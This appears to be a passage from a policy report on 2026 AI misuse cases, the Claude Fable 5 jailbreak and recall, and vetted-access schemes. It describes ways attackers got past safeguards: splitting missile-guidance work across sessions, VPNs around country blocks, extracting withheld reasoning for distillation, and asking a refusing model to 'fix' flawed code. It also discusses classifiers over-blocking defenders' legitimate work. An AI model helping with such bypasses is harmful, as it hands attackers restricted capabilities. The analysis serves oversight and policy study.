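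Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos models and credits their safeguards. That is plausible, since the attackers used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which had weaker cyber safeguards. But Fable 5 was generally available for only about 65 of the 274 days investigated. Criminals also had little reason to try to get past Fable's classifiers while they could get what they wanted from Opus. The stronger safeguards may have diverted attackers to other models more than they stopped attacks.

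Anthropic's analysis of its cyber bans covers more cases in less detail. It includes 832 accounts, which Anthropic found through automated safeguards and investigations. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that 67.3% of them, or about 560, had used AI to write malware.

### Influence campaigns and the trend towards automation

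OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 8, 2026) describes two propaganda campaigns that used ChatGPT. A Russian group ran a sham research centre in Latin America, and an Iranian group placed almost 100 articles under invented journalists' names. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI rated the Russian campaign Category 5, higher than any operation it had disrupted before.

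ChatGPT contributed less to the Russian campaign than the rating suggests. The operators mostly used it to write reports to an unknown superior. They also made fake leaked documents with it, but local employees produced much of the centre's published research, apparently without knowing whom they worked for (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). The safeguard that failed was OpenAI's block on users in Russia. The operators got around it with VPNs, which disguise a user's location. Identity checks might have kept them off ChatGPT, but the campaign could probably have continued without it. The group claimed to have run one of its deceptions in May 2026, about five months before OpenAI announced the bans, though the company may have closed the accounts earlier.

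Attackers' use of AI has become more autonomous. In October 2025, CyberScoop wrote that most of the hackers in OpenAI's latest report were using AI to speed up their existing methods. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) describes attackers who combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts, sometimes using different models at different stages. By September, Anthropic reported that in most of its cyber cases the AI carried out or coordinated the attack itself. As a result, according to CyberScoop, state hackers have lost the skill advantage they once had over lone criminals.

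Google has reported a similar change. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) covers the company's September findings that both criminals and states increasingly use AI to automate and scale up attacks. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), from November, describes attackers moving from basic prompts to systems in which several AI agents work on their own. Each company chooses which cases to publish, but the agreement is still significant because the companies have different models and users.

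The attacks in Anthropic's cases involved stolen passwords, phishing and unpatched equipment, and none depended on an entirely new technique. This supports the view that scale is a large part of what attackers gain from AI. Ordinary security measures, such as replacing exposed keys and installing patches, would also have prevented some of the damage regardless of who had access to Claude.

### Weapons engineers and virologists

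Anthropic also found a group in northern Yemen that used Claude Code to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but not all. The group hid what the software was for and split the work over many sessions so that no single session revealed the whole project. They test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude to help work out why. Anthropic banned the accounts, but by then the group had built simulation tools that worked without Claude.

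Vetting would probably have stopped this group from using Claude, since the group was unlikely to pass a genuine check of its identity and purpose. Better jailbreak resistance on single requests would have helped less, because many of the requests looked harmless by themselves.

The classifiers worked better in biology, but users avoided them. In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application about making the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Anthropic investigated the blocked request and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where the company offers no service. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. The platform then sent sensitive biology questions to other companies' more permissive models.

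Another researcher, who was planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals, exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Because the classifiers on stronger models blocked this kind of work, the researcher did all of it on Sonnet 4 and, after Anthropic retired that model, Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged the help mainly clerical. The protection here came from the weaker models' limited ability, which is a reason to check what older models can do before continuing to sell them with lighter safeguards.

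Anthropic doesn't claim that any of these scientists intended harm, and such research can also lead to vaccines and treatments. In one case, Opus 5 took about an hour to draft an entire grant application on how poxviruses evade the immune system, and the classifier allowed it because the project focused on weakening the virus. In two other cases, researchers redesigned toxins with little interference, since Anthropic had built the classifier to keep novices away from known weapons. The company concluded that it can safely offer the most advanced biological abilities only through programmes for trusted users. These cases support that conclusion better than a jailbreak would, because even a perfect classifier couldn't detect the researchers' intentions.

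### How soon open-weight models catch up

The Just Security article and the Knight First Amendment Institute essay both put open-weight models months behind the best closed ones, an estimate too vague to show exactly how long a restriction can matter. The lag also varies by ability, so an open model may match a closed one at finding flaws well before it can turn them into exploits.

Restricting access can protect people for longest when a bypass is found soon after launch, because the lag before open models catch up starts when an ability first appears, regardless of when someone finds the bypass. If open models need six months to catch up, a bypass found two days after launch leaves nearly the whole six months in which narrower access could protect people, while one found in the fifth month leaves a few weeks.

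A bypass can also shorten the lag. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes users who manipulated its models into reproducing the reasoning that OpenAI withholds from their answers. Other developers can use this reasoning for distillation. OpenAI traced the activity to the first week of July 2026 and announced on September 30 that it had stopped the campaign. The only misuse of a Fable or Mythos model in Anthropic's September report was also distillation. If someone trains an open-weight model on material copied this way, the bypass keeps causing harm after the developer has fixed it.

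Once an open model catches up with closed ones, its safeguards will give little protection because they are weaker and can be removed. Some attackers already have an alternative to closed models. A China-based developer of software for attacking air defences used Claude alongside a model that ran on the developer's own network and that no American company could switch off.

### Four years without a catastrophe

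People have been jailbreaking chatbots since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and no publicly known catastrophe has followed. This is some evidence that jailbreaks of older models weren't very dangerous, since very large numbers of people used those models and jailbreaks were easy to find. The novice biology trial also suggests that the models of mid-2025 gave beginners only modest help.

However, four years is a short time for observing rare disasters. By the 3/T bound used earlier for red-teaming, four years without a catastrophe are compatible with a rate of up to 0.75 a year, or one every 16 months.

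Suppose the true chance of a $1 trillion disaster is 1% a year. The probability of seeing none in four years is then about 96%, compared with 100% if the chance is zero, so four years without one is little evidence of which is right. Yet a 1% annual chance means an expected loss of $10 billion a year, 50 times the hypothetical $200 million benefit of general release in the earlier example.

The bound also assumes a constant rate, but the models keep changing. A model that can usually turn known browser crashes into working exploits has been on general sale for only about half a year. Counting only that half-year raises the upper bound to six catastrophes a year. The true rate is surely far lower, but the record is too short to show this, so the evidence has to come from capability tests and the strength of defences.

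Some misuse also goes undetected. Attackers who use stolen keys look like customers, users with zero data retention leave less for reviewers to read, and open-weight models leave the developer no record. Developers also catch careless people more easily than careful ones. One ShinyHunters operator exposed his server's address and several access codes, while Anthropic notes that more sophisticated users disguise harmful biology as ordinary research. Developers do catch some skilled attackers, including the Russian espionage group, which Anthropic's evidence connects to the state-backed hackers Midnight Blizzard.

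A catastrophe would be hard to overlook, but the preparations for one, or an AI model's part in it, are more likely to go unrecorded. Investigators of an outbreak might never learn that somebody had used a chatbot to plan the experiments behind it, and a weapons programme may take years to produce anything that outsiders notice.

Near misses would be more informative because there are more of them. Anthropic took a step in this direction when it reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states. It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science and some with notable dual-use potential. If developers regularly published such counts, along with how far each attacker got and how long detection took, outsiders could estimate b and d for real attackers. They can't do this from the published case studies, which were chosen because they are striking.

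## The recall and return of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, the US government forced Claude Fable 5 offline after hearing that researchers could get past its safeguards. Nobody has publicly shown that an attacker used the same method, and Anthropic's September 2026 report described no malicious hacking done with the model.

### From launch to shutdown

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a few vetted partners. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the company was releasing Fable 5 because it felt more confident in its guardrails. Anthropic says the government explicitly approved the release, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). An administration official complained to Axios that Anthropic had known a jailbreak was possible and released the model anyway. Both statements may be true,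 since Anthropic said at launch that it expected people to find some jailbreaks.

Pliny the Liberator claimed a jailbreak shortly after the launch. He posted screenshots of answers about hacking, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, SecurityWeek reports. Anthropic replied that Fable 5 had not written some of the answers and that the rest contained only public information. The first claim is plausible because flagged requests went to Opus 4.8. Anthropic also said Pliny had talked the model out of refusing but had not defeated the classifiers.

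Amazon's findings had more influence. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, and its researchers found a bypass while testing Fable 5. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the bypass on a White House call about something else, and officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so that day, and also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading model. It is unclear why Amazon ran the test, though Nolan (2026), in *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s Mythos model*, cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

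Accounts of Friday, June 12, conflict. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, an official describes hours of talks early that day in which the administration tried to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source describes a 1 p.m. Eastern call in which the company was given 90 minutes to take both models down and was told only that there was a national security threat. Anthropic left the models up and received an export-control order at 5:21 p.m.

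The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *15 posts tagged “jailbreaking”*, published a log from a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The model last answered just before 9:58 p.m. and was unavailable a minute later. Anthropic had taken under five hours to withdraw the hosted model worldwide.

### An export order that cut off everyone

The order was an "is informed" letter, a notice to a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign person access to either model. This covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

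The Commerce Department had long advised companies that using software remotely, without receiving its code, did not count as an export. Applying export controls to remote use of a model was therefore new. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada soon sued to overturn the order. The letter was secret until Bloomberg published it on June 16, according to an essay from the Harvard Law Review.

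Restricting a model by nationality is a poor response to a jailbreak, because an American attacker can use the same prompt. But officials seem to have wanted a complete shutdown. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that night after realising that the letter would require taking the models offline. Lutnick replied that this was the goal. Peter Swire, the former White House adviser, told Scientific American that he read the order the same way.

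A jailbreak of Fable 5 doesn't explain why the order also covered Mythos 5. Anthropic had already lifted the cyber safeguards for Mythos 5's users, so a way around Fable 5's safeguards gave them nothing new. Albergotti (2026) reported in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that the order came partly from a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the White House never raised this suspicion in their talks about the jailbreak and the order.

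Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, describe a dispute over who could use Mythos. The government had approved a list of 111 organisations, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. According to the same account, the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Amazon's report may have triggered an order that some officials already wanted. If so, the case is weaker evidence of how a government would respond to a jailbreak alone.

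### What Amazon's researchers found

Most of the public detail about Amazon's report comes from Katie Moussouris, whom Anthropic asked to review it. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, a post for her security firm, Luta Security, she writes that the researchers tested Fable 5, Mythos and Opus on open-source code with known flaws and on new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but repaired it when asked. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that tested the repairs.

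A repair reveals where the flaw was, and a script that tests the repair may also show how to trigger the flaw. Kahn (2026) points out in *‘Fix this code’* that an attacker could use the same process to find weaknesses.

Anthropic's description of the findings grew more serious. On June 12, it wrote that it had seen a demonstration in which the technique identified a few minor flaws that were already known. Its June 30 statement added the finding most likely to worry officials, which the first had left out: in one case, the model had produced code showing how to exploit a flaw.

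Anthropic also gave the same work to other models, and Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 (from the Chinese company Moonshot AI) could all identify the flaws that Fable 5 had found. All eight models that Anthropic tested on the exploit reproduced it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which is far weaker than Fable 5.

If those results are right, the answers in Amazon's report gave attackers almost no new capability. But Anthropic compared only the answers Amazon's researchers obtained, and an attacker might have got more from the same technique. An exploit that Haiku 4.5 can reproduce is easy. The danger depended on whether the technique could also elicit the harder exploit work at which Mythos 5 far outperformed Opus 4.8.

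Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos-class models. Moussouris's account supports this, since people had to do several of the steps by hand. Better evidence would come from trying the technique on tasks that Fable 5 can do and weaker models can't.

### The government's evidence

Officials gave a much more alarming account. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Axios also reported that at least five other companies had called officials, but did not say what the companies had found.

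Part of the disagreement may come from the phrase "access to Mythos". Every answer that gets past Fable 5's safeguards comes, in a sense, from Mythos, so people could use the phrase to mean either a single repaired file or unrestricted help with an attack.

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call". He said the government had based it on its own evaluation of the risks, and pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's AI testing body. He also said other departments had not reviewed the letter, according to S&P Global (2026).

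The government had little time for new tests. Jassy spoke to Bessent on Thursday, and by 1 p.m. on Friday the government was demanding a shutdown. A US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests once it became clear that the problem needed attention, but that statement doesn't establish whether it had the results before it sent the letter. The government had also helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, so its evaluation may have included older evidence.

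The public has only second-hand accounts of what the NSA concluded. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) says that NSA reviewers shared Amazon's concerns about possible jailbreaks. A US official told Axios that the NSA and CAISI later judged Anthropic's first fixes inadequate. TechSpot covered a report that Mythos had cracked classified NSA systems. If true, the report shows how dangerous the unrestricted model could be, but it does not show that Amazon's bypass unlocked the same ability.

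Outsiders could check very little of this:

| Claim | Who made it | Could outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 repaired flawed code after refusing to review it | Moussouris, from Amazon's report | Partly, by trying similar requests, but without Amazon's test code |
| The bypass opened the model's full cyber abilities | Administration officials | No |
| Other models find the same flaws | Anthropic and many security experts | Partly, by testing those models on similar code |
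| Eight other models reproduced the exploit | Anthropic | No, because they did not have the exploit |
| Anthropic refused to fix the bypass | A White House adviser | No, because the calls were private and Anthropic denies it |
| The first fixes were inadequate | A US official, describing the NSA's and CAISI's views | No |

Moussouris wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read Amazon's paper. Others may have seen it too, since a Wall Street Journal reporter told Sy and Hudgins on PBS that many cybersecurity experts who had seen the report thought the government had overreacted. Moussouris says Anthropic is not paying her, but the company chose her as a reviewer.

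On June 18, four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations behind the order. In their letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they also asked whether other public models had the same capability and whether the department had tested them against the same standard. Without this information, nobody outside the government can tell whether officials had evidence of a serious danger or reacted to an ordinary bypass.

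### Fix it or pause

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's case in a post on X. He said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak, and that the administration had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei refused, so the government reluctantly issued the order. He accused Anthropic of putting continuing to sell a consumer product ahead of safety.

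A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything and that the first call contained only the demand to withdraw Fable 5. The two sides may be describing the same conversations, since Amodei argued that the bypass was narrow and officials could easily have taken that as a refusal to act.

The government could justify a short pause without proof of a dangerous bypass. In the earlier invented example, general access is worth $200 million a year, but it causes $50 million of harm if few attackers get past the safeguards and $800 million if most do. If the chance of the worse case is above 20%, the expected harm exceeds the benefit, and pausing access makes sense until officials know more.

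But the worse case in that example assumes attackers already have the technique. Amazon had told Anthropic and the government about the bypass but had not made it public, and Anthropic was storing Fable 5's traffic and could search it for similar requests. Officials probably had time to test for a day or two before acting. Once Anthropic could show other models produced the same answers, the case for keeping Fable 5 offline became much weaker.

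Officials gave another reason that depended less on Amazon's findings. Axios's *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* reports one official as saying that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. This is an argument for using a delay to prepare, like Toner's adaptation buffer. Officials also said that no other model on the market posed the same risk, because none surpassed the level Mythos had set. The exploit tests give this claim some support, but the simulated network attacks give it much less.

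Anthropic warned that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt new releases across the industry. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted the law to set out a transparent, fair process grounded in technical facts. Its warning is convincing against a rule that recalls a model for any bypass. It is less convincing against a demand to fix a particular bypass or pause deployment, because developers can often patch a narrow one, as Anthropic did in less than three weeks.

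Moussouris objected to calling the finding a bypass. She argued that defenders routinely ask a model to fix code, explain the fix and write a test for it, so Fable 5 was doing what it should. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that the letter described Mythos-class models as "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. The signers know how defenders use these models, but Moussouris wrote that her colleagues had not yet read Amazon's paper. Their letter is therefore better evidence about how losing Fable 5 affects defenders than about what the bypass made possible.

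Moussouris is right that the requests resembled ordinary defensive work. They were still a bypass in the sense used here, because the researchers got around Fable 5 safeguards meant to stop ordinary users from searching code for flaws. Anthropic had blocked help that defenders need and attackers could already get elsewhere, which is the kind of request its safety margin covers.

### The demand for safeguards that nobody can bypass

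Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that, during the talks, the government went beyond asking for a fix and insisted on guardrails for Fable 5 that nobody could bypass. Many AI security experts replied that every current model can be jailbroken in some way and that nobody knows of a technical fix.

Developers can train and test their safeguards on only some of the ways to word a request. No amount of testing could prove that a developer had met the demand, as the earlier calculation for clean tests showed.

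Dual-use work presents another obstacle, because an attacker and a defender can send the same file with the same request to repair it. A classifier that blocks the attacker will also block the defender. Anthropic could make Fable 5 almost perfectly resistant to jailbreaks by having it refuse all work on code, but it would then be useless to programmers.

Some in the administration may not have wanted this. Sacks wrote about one jailbreak and said it should be easy to resolve. The final settlement was also much weaker than an absolute standard, so the officials in charge either dropped the demand or had never fully supported it.

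### Eighteen days of talks

Anthropic's senior technical staff reached Washington by Sunday, June 14, but by Tuesday the talks had stalled. According to the official who spoke to Axios, Anthropic wanted to prove it had already solved the problem, while CAISI and the NSA wanted further changes. On June 26, the government let a set of US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again, so the model with fewer safeguards came back first.

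Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. Anthropic had trained a new classifier on the behaviour in Amazon's report, and says it blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. If exactly 1% of attempts got through and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. But Anthropic says the answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker, and dozens of blocked attempts would leave a conspicuous record.

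The bigger weakness of the fix is that blocked requests go to Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws and produce the same exploit. If those tests were right, the new classifier hardly reduces what an attacker can get. The classifier would matter more if attackers could have used the technique for harder work that only Fable 5 can do.

The fix also made Fable 5 worse for ordinary users. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris called this "friendly fire" and pointed out that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos. Anthropic partly reversed this with Fable 5.1, which lets users do something close to what Amazon's researchers had needed a bypass to do.

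The government also obtained commitments about future models. Anthropic promised to give officials early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, with company staff to help with testing. It also promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, share new safeguards for independent testing, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. It agreed to work towards a voluntary security standard for the industry, and began drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with other companies.

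Lutnick's letter cited commitments like these as the reason for lifting the controls, and the Commerce Department reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic failed to meet its commitments. Early testing is probably the most valuable of these commitments. If officials can examine the safeguards before launch and agree with the developer on which bypasses would be serious, they have less reason to make a decision in an afternoon.

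Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This does not necessarily contradict the report that CAISI had found the first fixes inadequate, since safeguards can be strong overall and still fail against one technique. However, the favorable account comes from Anthropic, whose product was being tested, and the critical one comes from an unnamed official.

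### The cost to users

Fable 5 was public for about three and a half days, then offline for 18. Customers could still use Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models, so for most of them the direct loss was the difference in quality between Fable 5 and another good model. Defenders lost more if they needed the abilities that set Fable 5 or Mythos 5 apart. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5 before the shutdown.

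The loss of trust may last longer than the interruption. Nolan reports that European politicians used the shutdown to argue for AI that a foreign government can't switch off. Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, told Scientific American that he feared customers would turn from American companies to Chinese ones. If they chose open-weight models, nobody could recall the models after a serious bypass. Anthropic also warned investors that government actions could reduce its revenue and disrupt its business, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

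The episode also affected other developers. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request, and Axios reported on July 3 that the general release was still on hold. Moussouris says every American developer is now under pressure to make its safeguards oversensitive so that the government doesn't single it out.

Nobody knows how much harm the recall prevented. Estimating it would require knowing whether attackers had the technique, what they would have used it for, and whether they switched to another model, such as GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.8, which both stayed available throughout. The lack of known attacks through Fable 5 during those 18 days isn't evidence that the recall worked, because no such attacks are known from before or after it either.

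### Incentives for people who find jailbreaks

The case showed that reporting a narrow bypass to the right official can take a leading product off the market within about a day. Amazon was unlikely to exploit this because it had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose from the shutdown. A direct rival would have no such reason to hold back, and could pay a team to search for bypasses in a competitor's model and report them directly to federal officials, who might be unable to judge their severity quickly.

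Researchers who depend on a model for defensive work have the opposite incentive. They may keep quiet about a minor bypass if reporting it could cause every defender to lose access to the model, or lead to a filter that blocks their own work. The developer then can't fix the bypass, and anyone else who finds it can use it. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress similarly warned that the order could discourage developers from being open with the government about their models.

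But the order gave developers a strong reason to take reports seriously. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau can limit the spread of their models if they don't follow the voluntary process in the president's June order. Anthropic has since opened a programme on HackerOne, a bug bounty platform, where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. It is also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

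A reporting channel works best if people use it before they go to the government or the press. Researchers who find flaws in ordinary software commonly tell the maker first and give it time to prepare a fix. The same practice could work for narrow jailbreaks, except when attackers are already using one to cause serious harm. Amazon told Anthropic what it had found, but Amazon's chief executive spoke to the Treasury secretary within two days of the model's launch. Anthropic had little time to test the finding before the government demanded a shutdown.

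## Limited previews and vetted access in practice

Fable 5 was already on sale when a jailbreak report led to access being cut off. For the other leading models of spring and summer 2026, developers and officials mostly decided before launch who would get access, and jailbreaks mattered less in those decisions.

| Model | Who had it first | General release | Known effect of jailbreak findings |
|---|---|---|---|
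| Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations, from April 7 | Never | None |
| GPT-5.5 | Nearly 200 early-access partners | April 23 | New safeguards |
| Fable 5 | Anyone who signed up | June 9 | No access for 18 days, then new safeguards |
| GPT-5.6 | A small group of partners, from June 26 | July 9 | New safeguards |

### Mythos Preview and the missing safeguards

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company gave 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, access to Claude Mythos Preview at its launch. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered them all up to $100 million in free use so that they could repair widely used software before attackers had a comparable model.

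Anthropic thought the model could find and exploit flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and it had no safeguards it trusted to block that work. Anthropic therefore restricted the model without waiting for anyone to jailbreak it. It planned to try new safeguards first on an Opus model, where a failure would do less damage, and much of the testing of Fable 5's safeguards took place on Opus 4.8.

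In a May 22 update on Project Glasswing, Anthropic wrote that no AI developer, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for a Mythos-level model. It repeated the point on June 2 in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) and released Fable 5 a week later. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out how quickly the company had gone from that position to selling a public version.

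Anthropic may have finished the safeguards that week, or it may have decided that strong but imperfect ones were enough. AISI's results fit the second explanation better, since Anthropic released the model even though AISI had needed only a few hours to get answers to single questions about attacks.

### GPT-5.5 and the six-hour jailbreak

OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on general release 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. AISI's six-hour universal jailbreak led OpenAI to change the safeguards, but there is no sign that the jailbreak affected the launch date or who could use the model.

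OpenAI's decision rested partly on what GPT-5.5 could not do. The company reserves its highest cyber risk level, Critical, for models that can devise and carry out new attacks on well-defended targets by themselves. In tests lasting several days, GPT-5.5 found promising flaws in browsers and other hardened software but never built a complete exploit. Mythos Preview had chained several flaws in Linux, the system that runs most of the world's servers, to take full control of a machine. OpenAI and Anthropic may therefore have had similar thresholds for what was too dangerous to release, with only Mythos Preview exceeding them. AISI's two simulated network attacks also support this reading. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both, while GPT-5.5 completed one and failed on a simulated industrial control system.

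OpenAI also limited large-scale automated searches for flaws, and the chaining of several exploits, to members of Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that checks users' identity. But if the final safeguards didn't stop AISI's jailbreak, anyone who found it could have got much of this restricted help without applying to the programme.

### GPT-5.6 and the government's request

The US government requested the limits on GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on June 25 that the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy had asked OpenAI to give the model only to government-approved partners. The government had never asked an American developer to restrict a model before its launch. The request became public less than two weeks after the order against Fable 5.

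OpenAI complied but objected to making this the normal procedure, arguing in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process keeps the best tools from ordinary users, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI described its situation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. President Trump's June order also describes a voluntary framework, under which companies can give the government up to 30 days of early access. But after what happened to Fable 5, OpenAI had good reason to fear that a refusal would bring a compulsory order.

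OpenAI wrote that it chose a phased release partly because tests can't capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools. It also wanted to learn whether legitimate users could still finish their normal work under the stricter safeguards. A small preview can show this because honest users run into wrongful blocks during ordinary work, but it is a poor way to find jailbreaks, since trusted partners have little reason to attack the model.

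The preview lasted 13 days. The Commerce Department approved the wider release after further government testing, according to Politis' *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 on Thursday After US-Requested Delay*, which cites Axios. OpenAI went ahead with the release even though AISI expected to find more universal jailbreaks. OpenAI links AISI's earlier findings to changes in the safeguards but not to the length of the preview. Officials may have considered jailbreaks in their own tests, and if so, jailbreaks contributed to the delay.

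### One model in two versions

Anthropic released one model as two products, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable is available to the public, while Mythos is limited to vetted users and answers many of the requests that Fable's classifiers block. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) describes the same split for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September, and Anthropic repeated it with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November.

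Most users lose little from this. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% on a test of scientific research tasks. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened.

Security professionals lose far more. OpenAI's equivalent arrangement, Daybreak, offers vetted defenders different tiers of access, including a less guarded model called GPT-5.6-Cyber. That model completed 95.0% of advanced cyber requests, compared with 2.0% for the lower tier and 1.5% for the guarded public model. Defenders who qualified only for the lower tier therefore got almost no more help with advanced work than the public did. OpenAI still monitors even its most trusted users and blocks the most dangerous requests.

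Anthropic has moved from choosing partners to taking applications. In October, it reorganised its Cyber Verification Program into three levels of access and said it would move the Glasswing partners into one of them, Specialized Access. Life scientists apply through a separate programme. Prices have also fallen, from the $25 per million input tokens (fragments of text a model processes) that Glasswing partners paid for Mythos Preview after their free credits ran out to $8 for Mythos 5.2.

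The two-version arrangement has a weakness that Project Glasswing did not. An attacker had to obtain a partner's access to use Mythos Preview, but anyone who signs up for Fable can send requests to the same underlying model that vetted users have. Only the public version's safeguards keep Fable users from using the restricted abilities, however strictly Anthropic checks applicants for Mythos.

Suppose 1% of attackers can get through the vetting, by fraud or with a stolen key, and 5% can get past the public version's safeguards. If the two are independent, about 6% of attackers can reach the restricted abilities. Halving the share who get through the vetting lowers this only to about 5.5%, while halving the share who get past the public safeguards lowers it to about 3.5%.

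OpenAI reports that the monitoring system in its public safeguards for GPT-5.6 flagged 80.6% of high-risk cyber activity and 94.8% of high-risk biology activity on deliberately difficult test cases. An attacker who needs many answers would probably trigger it at some point, and the model's refusal training and account bans add protection. But the system missed about a fifth of the cyber activity, which is a high rate if a single answer contains what the attacker needs.

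Anthropic is also trying to give defenders the model's results without letting them prompt it. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user has direct access to a model. Since August 21, Anthropic's business customers have been able to scan their code with Mythos 5 through a product called Claude Security. They receive a list of flaws with suggested repairs but can't ask Mythos 5 for an exploit.

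This is a promising way to reach more defenders, but a list of flaws also helps attackers. Anthropic says the tool scans code that the customer owns. That limit may be hard to enforce for open-source software, because anyone can copy it and submit it as their own.

Monitoring of vetted users has a gap too, because the temporary exemption from data retention also covers some verified security customers who use Mythos 5.2. If someone stole and used one of those customers' keys, Anthropic would have few records to investigate, even though the thief would be using its least guarded model.

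### What the head start achieved

Using Mythos Preview, Anthropic and its partners quickly found many software flaws, including more than 10,000 by May 22 that they rated high or critical in severity. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6.

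Repairs to open-source software came much more slowly. As of May 22, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to open-source projects and knew of 97 repairs, according to the company's count quoted in a message on Openwall (2026), an open-source security site. By November 2, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws and knew of 629 repairs. The share repaired had doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the number still waiting had tripled to about 4,460. Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and the projects repaired about three. At that pace, the projects would need nearly four years to clear the backlog, even if nobody reported another flaw.

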